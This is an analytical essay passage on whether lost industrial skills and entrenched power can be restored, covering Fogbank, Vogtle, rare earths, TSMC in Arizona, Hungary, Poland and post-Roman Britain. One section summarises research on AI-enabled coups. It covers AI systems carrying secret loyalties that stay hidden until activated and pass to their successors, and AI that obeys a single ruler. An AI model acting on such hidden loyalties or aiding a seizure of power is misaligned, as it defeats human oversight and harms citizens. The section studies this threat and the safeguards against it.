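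In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute the argument, often made by people who think nuclear disarmament is futile, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They draw on the history of how the weapons spread and on the recollections of people who designed them. If drawings and physics were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb could have copied it quickly. But the Soviet Union needed four years, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project, even though it had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952.

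Designers also needed judgement to decide which results to trust, because their computer programs only approximated an explosion. They learned this by comparing predictions with real tests. After the United States stopped its test explosions in 1992, new designers could no longer learn this way. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work ceased and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the technology.

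A later team would know that a bomb is possible and would have the textbooks and far better computers, so uninvention in this sense makes rebuilding harder but not impossible. The dates of the first Soviet and British bombs are also weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. Both countries had to build reactors and extract plutonium in war-damaged economies, and might have been slow even with perfect instructions.

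Supporters of disarmament would see a lasting loss of the skill to build nuclear weapons as a success. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the erosion of tacit knowledge is only part of what would make disarmament hard to undo. A state would also have to dismantle the materials, institutions and ideas that support the weapons.

### Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme has tested whether people can relearn a lost process. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead on American submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990, when the last warhead was finished. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

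The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. NNSA knew that this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

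The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. Work at the pilot plant paused when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. NNSA also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

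In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the revived work on a substitute, and $24 million to keep the idle warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready. Some accounts give $92 million, which counts the substitute twice.

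The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* retells an explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records and produced Fogbank purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities to work as intended, so they had to change the process to put it back. The records evidently did not identify the impurity as an ingredient. Fogbank differs slightly from the baker's dough in that the original workers may not have known the impurity mattered either, in which case rehiring them would not have solved the problem.

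Critics deny that the delay shows a loss of expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, reads the GAO report as evidence of terrible management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that restarting production only required NNSA to give it some emphasis, and notes that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. Both groups oppose new warheads, so they had reasons to play down the loss, and supporters of new warheads had reasons to exaggerate it.

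GAO's dates partly support the critics, because the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. But even the original plan allowed two years for relearning, and relearning took about two and a half years after the plant opened, with the weapons laboratories giving it priority. That was less than a third of the eight years between the start of the programme and the first warhead. Most of the rest went to building the plant and to funding decisions that had little to do with lost knowledge.

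### Why a supply chain is harder to restore

NNSA was Fogbank's only customer, and it paid for both the plant and the research. In most industries, separate organisations buy the product, pay for the plant and fund the research, and each may wait for the others to act first.

Suppose that building a reactor takes a forge for the heavy parts, a construction firm with trained welders, and an electricity company to order it. Suppose also that each party that invests gains 10 units if the other two invest and loses 12 if either does not. Investing is then worthwhile only if the chance that both others will invest is above 12/22, or about 55%. If each party thinks that each of the others is 70% likely to invest, the chance that both will is only 49%, so nobody invests, although all three would profit if they all did.

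Longer chains require more confidence: a party that depends on two others has to be about 74% sure that each will invest, but one that depends on four has to be 86% sure of each. If a government promises to cover losses so that a failed investment costs 4 instead of 12, the required confidence falls to 53% with two others and 73% with four. The guarantee may cost the government nothing, because nobody claims on it if everyone invests.

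The example assumes that the industry is profitable once everyone has joined. A new or revived industry usually isn't, because inexperienced workers make mistakes and the first products cost more than customers would normally pay. A guarantee against other people's failure to invest does not cover those losses. Someone has to bear them, often for years, and later builders may gain from the experience instead of whoever paid for it.

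### Nuclear reactors in Georgia

American firms once built dozens of reactors, but they started almost none between the late 1970s and 2013, when construction began on two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia. The reactors were due to open in 2016 and 2017 but opened in July 2023 and April 2024. Their owners planned to spend about $14 billion and spent $31 billion, according to Associated Press calculations in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. The total is nearly $35 billion with the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to leave the project.

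Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, abandoned it that year after spending over $9 billion.

Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, divide Vogtle's problems into those of a "first of a kind" and those of a "first in a long time". The AP1000 was a new design, and work began before the design was complete. The design kept changing during almost all of construction, and many of the changes needed the regulator's approval. After the long gap in construction, the builders also had to train a workforce and create a supply chain. Factories that had served the oil and gas industry switched to making large sections of the reactor buildings, but they applied the nuclear quality rules badly, and workers had to redo much of what they made.

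China had kept building reactors during the long gap in US construction, so its workforce and suppliers had recent experience. Yet its first four AP1000s took 8.6 to 9.4 years instead of the planned four and a half to five. Vogtle's took a little over ten. Spangler and colleagues attribute 13 to 16 months of Vogtle's delay to the bankruptcy and the pandemic. Without those months, Vogtle's reactors would have taken about as long as the slowest Chinese one. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the new design rather than from lost skills.

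The costs differ far more. Vogtle cost about $15,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2024 dollars, against roughly $2,400 in 2018 dollars for the first Chinese pair of reactors. Lower Chinese wages explain part of this, so the difference does not measure how much expertise the United States had lost.

China then started a second series, which reached its early construction stages 48% sooner on average. Most of those reactors were unfinished when Spangler and colleagues wrote, so a halving of total construction time was still a projection. However, a larger Chinese reactor based on the AP1000 went from first concrete to the grid in 5.3 years. Spangler and colleagues attribute the faster construction to a steady flow of orders, Chinese suppliers, and a deliberate effort to pass lessons from one project to the next.

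The United States had no such series ready when Vogtle was finished. The Department of Energy reported that the AP1000 projects had trained more than 30,000 workers and that Vogtle's second new reactor had cost about 20% less than the first. Spangler and colleagues could not confirm from the construction dates that the builders had learned from the first reactor, because the two reactors shared a workforce and a delay on one held up the other. They project that the next pair will cost $10,000 per kilowatt and take seven years, but they warn that the savings depend on building without long gaps, when welders can leave for other work, such as gas terminals, and take their experience with them.

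The US government is now trying to restart the whole supply chain at once. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for up to ten AP1000 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The loans are for parts that buyers must order years ahead. Few plants in the world can make the heaviest forgings, and early orders give them a reason to expand before construction starts. Westinghouse and its partner in each project must each commit $500 million before they can draw on the loans, which gives each some assurance that the other will not drop out. Westinghouse thinks the loan program could save up to three years.

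In October the NRC renewed the AP1000 reactor's certification and incorporated lessons from experience, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse to qualify BWXT for AP1000 component manufacture* (2026) reported in November that a Canadian supplier is also qualifying to make key parts.

Some of the skill may come from South Korea. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reported a $120 billion framework agreement in October for eight reactors in the United States, two of them to a South Korean design. South Korean engineers developed that design from an American one they licensed in the 1980s, and they kept building reactors while American firms did not. But the Commerce Department had not decided where the eight reactors would go, and the companies still have to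 meet conditions to get the loans. The official target is to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, six years after Vogtle was finished.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. The ores are fairly common, but the metals are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A plant typically passes a solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which improves the purity slightly. Operators need long practice to keep the sequence in balance.

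The Mountain Pass mine in California dominated the world supply of rare earths from the 1960s to the 1980s. It stopped separating them in 1998, after leaks of waste water, and stopped mining in 2002, when Chinese producers were selling for less. Magnet making also left the United States. General Motors sold its magnet business in 1995 to a group that included Chinese firms, which later moved production to China.

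Potential funders showed little concern about relying on China for rare earths until 2010, when China held back exports to Japan during a territorial dispute and prices rose roughly tenfold. The American company Molycorp spent more than $1 billion on a new plant at Mountain Pass. Prices then collapsed while the plant was struggling to reach its planned output, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015.

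The same collapse nearly destroyed Lynas, an Australian company that separates its ore in Malaysia. But Lynas owed money to a government-backed Japanese venture that had put in $250 million to secure a supply outside China. The lenders gave Lynas more time to repay, and it survived to become the largest producer outside China. In 2025 it began producing dysprosium, one of the scarcer heavy rare earths, which until then only China had separated on a commercial scale. The two companies' ores and plants also differed, so the lenders' patience may not fully explain why their outcomes differed, but it is a large part of the explanation.

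Mountain Pass reopened under a new owner, MP Materials, which at first sent its ore concentrate to China for processing and began separating the main magnet metals itself in 2023. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several heavy rare earths, and within weeks some Western car factories stopped work because they lacked magnets. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials. It also guaranteed the company $110 per kilogram for the main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time, and agreed to take the output of a new magnet factory due to open in 2028. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion.

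The guaranteed price protects the company from the low Chinese prices that ruined Molycorp, but it does less to restore know-how. China still does about nine tenths of the world's rare earth separation and makes an even larger share of the strongest magnets. In 2023 it banned the export of several of the technologies involved. The skills survive abroad, but mostly among people who have a reason not to teach them.

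### Advanced chips in Arizona

The United States made more than a third of the world's chips in 1990 and about an eighth by 2020, when the most advanced ones came from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, had a reason to teach Americans its skills because its largest customers were American and Washington was pressing it to build in the United States. In May 2020 it announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona, that would start production in 2024.

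TSMC supplied the know-how mainly by moving people. It sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought in experienced Taiwanese technicians to help install the equipment. American building unions objected to the foreign workers, and in 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who could install the specialised machines. In 2024 about half of the factory's roughly 2,200 staff had come from Taiwan.

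Volume production began at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. TSMC reported that the share of usable chips was about as high as in its Taiwanese factories. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia showed the first wafer (a silicon disc that is cut into many chips) of its Blackwell AI processors made in Phoenix. Outside estimates put the first factory's capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's total. A second factory should start production in 2027.

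By 2025 the planned investment in Arizona had grown to $165 billion, though this now covers six factories as well as packaging plants and a research centre. The US government had promised $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. The Arizona subsidiary lost money every year until 2025, when it reported its first quarterly profit.

Whether this counts as a recovery depends on what was lost. The ability to make advanced chips on American soil came back in under five years. But Arizona has only partly restored the country's ability to keep up without outside help, because TSMC still develops its newest processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first, and the first AI chips from Phoenix had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. The comparison with Vogtle also needs care, because the United States never stopped making chips, and Phoenix already had Intel's factories, with their suppliers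 and engineers.

### Could not return, or not needed

These skills were all missing for a long time, but for much of that time nobody was trying to recover them. The table separates these idle years from the years of funded effort. The chip plant's idle period is hard to date because American firms fell behind gradually.

| Case | Practice stopped | Funded restart | Function returned | Idle years | Rebuilding years |
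|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 1990 | 2000 | 2008 | 10 | 8 |
| Large reactors in the US | Late 1970s (last new starts) | 2013 | 2023 | About 35 | 10 |
| Separation at Mountain Pass | 1998 | 2010 | 2023, magnet metals only | 12 | 13, with a bankruptcy |
| Advanced chips in Arizona | Late 2010s | 2020 | End of 2024 | A few | 4½ |

Each of these functions returned at least partly within 13 years of its restart, even though Fogbank's makers had retired and the reactor builders had an unfinished design. The idle years were mostly due to a lack of demand. The Navy needed no new Fogbank in the 1990s, and electricity companies that could burn cheap gas had little reason to order reactors. It is misleading to say that the skills could not have returned during those years.

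V.C. Summer comes closest to a real inability to build, because its owners had money and customers but still could not finish the reactors at a price they were willing to pay. Molycorp's case is mixed, since its plant worked poorly and its market collapsed at the same time.

The speed of recovery seems to depend on who still had the skill and who would pay. Recovery was fastest in Arizona, which had a willing teacher and a company that could absorb years of losses. At Mountain Pass, the best teachers were competitors, and the first investors could not survive a fall in prices. Fogbank had no teacher, which would normally be the worst position, but its customer had no acceptable alternative, kept paying, and needed only a small quantity. These four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes.

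These four cases are also a favourable selection, because governments paid to restore them as matters of national security. Nobody keeps a similar record of trades that no government wanted to restore. All four except Fogbank also had working examples abroad. People in post-Roman Britain who lost a craft may have had less chance to relearn it from elsewhere, and if every country gave up a skill to AI at about the same time, there would be no country like Taiwan to relearn it from.

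Demand can also return much faster than lost skills can be rebuilt. The Navy could keep old warheads in service for another year by replacing their ageing parts, so the delay to Fogbank was expensive but tolerable. The car factories that ran out of magnets in 2025 stopped within weeks of the export controls, and the new American magnet factory will not open until 2028. Before 2025 a carmaker could reasonably have said that it did not need an American supplier, but once it did, even the fastest possible rebuild would have taken several years longer than it could wait.

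## Whether entrenched rulers and firms can be removed

Entrenchment means using a position of power to make its holder harder to remove. Once a society has lost the power to remove a ruler or a dominant firm, repair means defeating an opponent who has money, staff and strong reasons to stay. The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank faced no such opponent. Delay helps the holder, because each extra year in power gives them time to strengthen their position.

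### How time in office makes removal harder

In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán governed from 2010 until his party, Fidesz, lost the April 2026 election. As Scheppele explains in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026), Fidesz gave loyalists terms of six, nine or twelve years in offices that were supposed to be independent. Its allies took over 80% of media outlets, and it handed 21 universities and other public institutions to private foundations. A Sovereignty Protection Office could use the state's most intrusive surveillance tools on anyone, without court oversight, and it investigated the opposition politician Péter Magyar once he looked like an electoral threat. According to *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, Fidesz also greatly extended the list of subjects that need "cardinal laws", which parliament can change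 only by a two-thirds majority.

These tools support one another. Public contracts enrich a ruler's friends, who then buy newspapers, and the editors don't report on the contracts. A corrupt ruler also has more to fear from defeat with each year in office, because prosecutors will have more to investigate.

Long judicial terms show how an incumbent's advantage grows with time in power. Hungary's Constitutional Court has 15 judges, who until this year served 12-year terms. If those terms ended at regular intervals, a seat would fall vacant about every ten months. A ruler would fill five seats in four years, which is a minority, and ten in eight years. After an eight-year rule, the successor would spend four years replacing the five judges whom the old ruler did not choose. The old ruler's majority would therefore last about six years after the ruler left, longer than the successor's whole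 term. Orbán had been in power long enough to fill all 15 seats, and only five of those terms were due to end by 2030.

### Powers that outlast a crisis

Governments can also keep extra powers without planning to. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises work as a ratchet, with the American government gaining powers in each great crisis of the twentieth century, such as the world wars and the Depression, and afterwards giving up only some of them. In his account, the public accepts controls in a crisis that it would normally reject. By the time the crisis ends, some officials and firms depend on the controls, courts have approved them and voters are used to them. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do.

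It is difficult to show that the crises caused the growth. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world, so the American government might have grown a good deal anyway. Government can also shrink a lot after a crisis. US federal spending fell from more than 40% of the economy in 1944 to less than 12% in 1948, not far above its pre-war level. Higgs thought spending was a poor measure of a government's power, but it is much easier to measure than the reach of its authority.

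Hungary's recent history fits his account quite well. Orbán's majority kept renewing a state of emergency that began with the pandemic in 2020. Magyar's first bill as prime minister ended it, but the bill ran to sixty pages because the government had to replace or phase out many of the emergency decrees.

### How often countries reverse an autocratic turn

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 98 of the 204 finished turns towards autocracy between 1900 and 2022, or 48%, led to a reversal. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% (32 of 46) since then. The paper uses the Electoral Democracy Index of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, which scores countries from 0 to 1. An autocratic turn is a fall of at least 0.10 over a period of decline, and it counts as a reversal if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the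 fall. On average the fall took 2.9 years, the low point lasted 2.4 and the recovery took 3.7. In 91 of the 98 cases, the country ended about as democratic as before the fall, or more so.

The recent figure may be too optimistic, because 40 more turns were still in progress in 2022. If none of them led to a reversal, the share since the mid-1990s would be 37%, a little lower than before. If they follow the recent pattern, about 28 of them will lead to a reversal.

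Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used the same data but asked whether recoveries last. They object that 36 of the 68 cases where a country regained roughly its old score started and ended below 0.5, their minimum for a democracy. So they kept only cases that ended in democracy after a period of authoritarian rule, and called a recovery enduring if the score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. They count 19 recoveries before 1994 and say 81.8% of them endured. They count 21 after 1994, of which only Mali's and Malawi's endured, and neither country was still a democracy in the sixth year.

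The paper's percentages contain small errors. No whole number out of 19 gives the reported 81.8%. Five of the 21 later recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to judge them. Two of the remaining 16 is 12.5%, not the reported 10.5%. These errors are much too small to explain the gap between the two periods.

If a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, climbs back to 0.68 and then slips to 0.62, Nord and colleagues count a successful reversal, and the later slip is too small to be a new autocratic turn. Bianchi and colleagues count the same recovery as failed, although the country is still a democracy. Scheppele writes that 90% of recent recoveries led to "another autocratic episode" within five years, which is more than Bianchi and colleagues' test shows. Some decline is likely after any recovery, because the measurement starts from a high point, but older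 recoveries held up far better than recent ones. Many of the older ones followed the Second World War, which had destroyed the autocrats' power completely, whereas today's defeated autocrats usually keep a party and millions of voters.

The two studies also disagree about individual countries. Nord and colleagues open with Zambia, where the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after years of growing repression. Bianchi and colleagues write that Hichilema's reforms soon stalled and that the government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. They think new leaders often keep the extra powers they inherit, and that the old regime's officials and laws are harder to remove than people expect.

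Neither study measures recovery over a human lifetime. Argentina's last military dictatorship ran from 1976 to 1983, and Nord and colleagues do not count its end as a reversal because the recovery began six years after the decline had stopped. Yet Argentina has been a democracy for more than 40 years since, so for a person born in 1970 the loss was temporary.

Slow declines are reversed less often. According to V-Dem's 2025 policy brief *U-turns*, no democracy that broke down had regained its earlier level if the decline lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. This is consistent with entrenchment growing over time but does not prove it, because countries with a weak opposition are likely to have both longer declines and fewer recoveries.

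### Poland after 2023

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed for eight years, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own judges and took control of the public media. V-Dem classes Poland as a democracy that narrowly avoided breakdown, so it should be easier to repair than most. In 2023 a coalition led by Donald Tusk won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, but the president, a PiS ally, could still veto laws, and overriding a veto takes 276 votes.

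The new government could quickly change what ministers controlled. It replaced the heads of the public broadcasters within days, and early in 2024 the European Commission agreed to release up to €137 billion that it had withheld over the rule of law. Changes that needed legislation mostly stalled. When parliament passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda used his veto and the Tribunal itself to stop them. The government also considered selectively setting aside PiS laws, but the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, rejected its first plans.

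Tusk's side could have removed the veto by winning the presidency in June 2025, but the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, narrowly won. Scheppele judged in mid-2026 that the coalition had made only modest gains, with the next parliamentary election due in 2027. Keeping the presidency has been enough for PiS to preserve much of its system.

### Hungary after April 2026

Magyar's party, Tisza, was in a much stronger legal position. It won 54% of the vote and about 70% of the seats, more than the two thirds it needed to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that Fidesz had won almost the same shares in 2022. The electoral system that had kept Orbán secure for years gave Magyar the power to undo Orbán's other changes.

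Scheppele, writing before parliament acted, expected President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms. She also pointed out that, under the constitution, a council of three Orbán appointees could refuse to approve the budget, and the president could then dissolve parliament if no budget passed by 31 March. In July, however, parliament passed an amendment that ended Sulyok's term, and he signed it, as Euronews reported in *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). Sulyok's successor is András Baka, who headed the Supreme Court until Orbán's government cut his term short in 2011.

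The table, based on OSW and Scheppele, sets out what the government had changed after its first hundred days.

| Protection for the old system | Changed by August 2026 | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal president | Parliament ended his term | None, though the new president's term is transitional |
| Constitutional Court | Four of 15 judges left, including its president | Eleven judges from the Orbán years |
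| Budget veto | Parliament abolished it | A deficit of about 6% of GDP |
| Cardinal laws | Parliament can now change tax and public finance laws by a simple majority | Other subjects still need two thirds |
| Public media | New managers and new editorial rules | A media regulator whose president's term runs to 2030 |
| Universities in private foundations | The government announced plans to abolish the foundations | Restoring public control |

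Constitutional amendments take much longer to affect the people in office. Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* reports that many senior officials are still loyal to Orbán and that the government is replacing large numbers of them. The president of the Supreme Court spent years choosing judges who suited Fidesz, and they will keep deciding cases unless somebody removes them. Some losses may be permanent, because no later reform can recover funds that have expired. Hungary reached an agreement in May to unlock €16.4 billion of European money, but Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, warned that part of the frozen funds was close to its expiry date.

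The speed of the changes has drawbacks. Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary* (2026) that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. Any future two-thirds majority can now cite a precedent for dismissing a president it dislikes. Parliament has also limited prime ministers to eight years in office and members of parliament to 12, counting past terms. Orbán therefore cannot return as prime minister, and many Fidesz members cannot stand at the next election.

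Supporters answer that a slower approach would have left Orbán's appointees in charge, and Poland's experience is a good argument for their view. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that many Hungarians agree, though analysts there warn of a backlash.

So far, Hungary is strong evidence that opponents can legally dismantle a system that a ruler spent 16 years building. But doing so took a majority large enough to amend the constitution. With 60% of the seats, Tisza could have formed a government but not amended the constitution, and it would probably have faced the same president, court and budget council for years. By the test Bianchi and colleagues use, nobody will know before the early 2030s whether the recovery has lasted.

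### Dominant firms

Dominant firms face competition, which Pierson thinks works poorly in politics. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market in the early 2000s, largely because it came with Windows. But anyone could install another browser in minutes, and Google's Chrome overtook it around 2012. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022.

Google's own search engine has been harder to displace. In August 2024 an American court found that Google, which handled about 90% of US searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. It paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default choice on other companies' phones and browsers. These deals brought in more searches, and so more data for improving its results and more revenue to pay for the next deals. In 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell Chrome. AI chatbots may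 still displace Google's search engine, as Chrome displaced Microsoft's browser, but Google has kept its position for well over a decade.

### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Rulers who want to ignore an election, or to stay in power without one, need many people to cooperate. After Orbán's defeat, state employees, including some in the security services, wrote to Magyar's team to pledge their loyalty. Others passed on scans of documents their superiors had ordered them to shred. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos held on for more than 13 years after declaring martial law, then fell within four days in February 1986 when part of the army changed sides and crowds protected the rebels.

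Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a small group could seize power and keep it without persuading many people to help. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario requires someone to seize power deliberately.

They describe three ways it could happen. First, a head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. Second, someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and the government later buy. The systems would behave normally until it was time to act on that loyalty, and they could pass it on to their successors if they helped design them. Third, a few people in a company or government might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at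 hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

Replacing human enforcers with machines would matter most after a ruler has seized power. Entrenched rulers have often fallen because their own side deserted them, and an opposition can hope for this even when it has no votes, money or support from the courts. A ruler with machine enforcers would not face that risk. The ruler would still die, and regimes are often weak during successions, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could preserve an institution's goals and enforce them indefinitely.

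One objection to this argument is that a ruler will need people to hold streets and buildings until robots can do most of what soldiers do. This may delay the danger, but it does not remove it, because past coups have often succeeded with a small force while the rest of the army stood aside. Another objection is that rivals, courts and foreign governments will also have AI, and could use it to detect or resist a plot. This objection is strong when several groups have systems of similar quality, but weak if one group is far ahead.

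Coups are also extremely rare in rich, established democracies. But if they are rare partly because plotters there cannot find enough accomplices, their rarity is weak evidence about a world in which plotters need hardly any. Davidson and colleagues do not claim that such a coup is inevitable. They propose that developers make AI systems refuse to help with one, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several branches of government share access to the most capable AI. The danger of sharing access is that it puts powerful tools for hacking and weapons design in more hands. All of these safeguards have to be in place before anyone seizes power, because afterwards the people with the most to lose from them would decide whether to keep them.

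## How long economic recovery took after Roman rule

When Roman rule in Britain ended around 410, so did the army's pay, the tax system and the supply of coins. Many everyday crafts soon disappeared, and some took three centuries to return. Removing a ruler does not always damage an economy, and Hungary's kept working after the election of April 2026. Hardly any texts survive from fifth-century Britain, so researchers measure the loss from pots, ruins, bones and traces of pollution, and each gives a different recovery time.

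### What disappeared from lowland Britain

Roman workshops made good pottery in enormous quantities, and it reached the poor as well as the rich. In an extract from *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes a peasant in northern Italy who might eat off tableware from the Naples area, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. He thinks good pottery was not this abundant and widespread again in the lands of the former empire until perhaps the fourteenth century.

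Britain lost more than most places. Potters there stopped using the wheel early in the fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years, according to *A Return to Prehistory?* (Ward-Perkins 2005). Building in mortared stone or brick also disappeared, but that could partly reflect a change of taste, since such buildings were a Roman form of display. The loss of the wheel is better evidence of economic decline because the wheel is just a faster way to make thin, even pots. Some luxuries survived, and around the early seventh century a ruler was buried at Sutton Hoo in East Anglia with Mediterranean silver and superb local gold jewellery. The grave also held a plain pottery bottle, probably a prized import because it was made on a wheel, though a peasant in Roman times could have owned one much like it.

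Smelting, plank-making, quarrying, commercial butchery, horticulture and tanning also largely disappeared in the generations around 400, according to a description of the historian Robin Fleming's book *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). Fleming writes in *The ritual recycling of Roman building material in late 4th- and early 5th-century Britain* (2018) that smiths in lowland Britain made most of their copper-alloy and lead objects from scavenged metal until the early sixth century. Builders took almost all the stone for their churches from Roman ruins until the eleventh century, she said in a lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010). People in the lowlands went on making pots by hand, and a wheel-made pottery industry started at Ipswich around 700, so the 600 years without pottery that she describes in the same report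 is too long for that region.

Potters seem to have lost their tacit knowledge over a couple of generations, while they were still trying to use it. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming describe some vessels as "slightly odd", such as a matching jug and cup from a grave at Baldock in Hertfordshire. Both are wheel-made and look Roman but belong to no known type. Local potters seem to have been copying wares that distant workshops no longer delivered. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, the last potters used badly prepared clay and lined their kilns clumsily. From the middle of the fifth century, fewer and fewer Roman techniques remained.

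The loss may have been slower than the usual date of 400 suggests. Archaeologists date late Roman pottery by the coins they find with it, and the Roman government stopped sending coins to Britain soon after 400. People could have used the old coins for decades, so pots found with them may be younger than they look. The regional studies in *Romano-British Pottery in the Fifth Century* find Roman types still in use after 400. Heritage Calling's *What Happened After the End of Roman Rule in Britain?* reports that a villa owner at Chedworth in Gloucestershire had a new mosaic floor laid after 424, though it was less skilfully made than the older ones. This evidence of a slower decline does not make the eventual loss any smaller.

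### How an economy simplifies

Ward-Perkins found the loss of the potter's wheel "hard to credit" and could only presume that too few customers remained to support a specialist potter. The wheel could fall out of use this way even if everyone still knew how to use it.

Suppose that a potter spends 40 days a year maintaining a wheel, a kiln and a workshop, and that each pot then takes 0.05 days to make. A hand-made pot needs no workshop but takes 0.125 days. If the potter makes N pots a year, the wheel saves work only when

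0.05 + 40/N < 0.125

which means that N must be above about 533. If each household buys eight pots a year, the potter needs at least 67 households. With 500 households in reach, each pot costs 0.06 days of work, about half as much as a hand-made one. If the roads become unsafe and coins run out, so that only the nearest 50 households can buy, a wheel-made pot costs 0.15 days. Giving up the wheel is then sensible. The potter also has to farm, since 400 pots no longer provide a living, and has no reason to train an apprentice in a method that nobody uses.

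Economic simplification is this process repeated across many trades. People specialise and trade less and make more for themselves, so they need more labour for poorer goods. A potter who goes back to farming stops buying tools from the smith, who then has fewer customers too. Town life had also made people more productive. *Identification and measurement of intensive economic growth in a Roman imperial province* (2024) found that, in Roman Britain, three measures of economic activity all rose faster than population as settlements grew. People probably lost that advantage when they left the towns.

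The Roman state had created many of the potters' customers. Simon Esmonde Cleary's (2022) review of Fleming's book sets out Fleming's argument that taxation shaped the whole economy. Officials collected grain and other goods as tax and moved them to soldiers and other consumers. Pots travelled on the same supply lines, some as containers for the tax goods. Soldiers and officials also spent their pay in the towns. In the late fourth century, a few large potteries made much of the pottery and relied on the state to keep transport safe. Once the state could no longer do this, potteries that sold across several regions were worse off than those that had always supplied nearby villages.

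### Lead in the Greenland ice

Pots and buildings show what people used, but lead pollution comes closer to a yearly measure of output. Romans extracted silver from lead-rich ores, and wind carried some of the lead from their furnaces to Greenland, where snow buried it.

For *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) melted a long ice core and measured its lead more than 21,000 times, about nine times for each year. They dated the ice by counting its annual layers, which is accurate to within one or two years for this period. They then subtracted the lead that came from dust and volcanoes, and used a model of winds and rainfall to estimate how much Europe had emitted. The estimated totals could be wrong by a factor of two, but the timing of rises and falls is much more certain.

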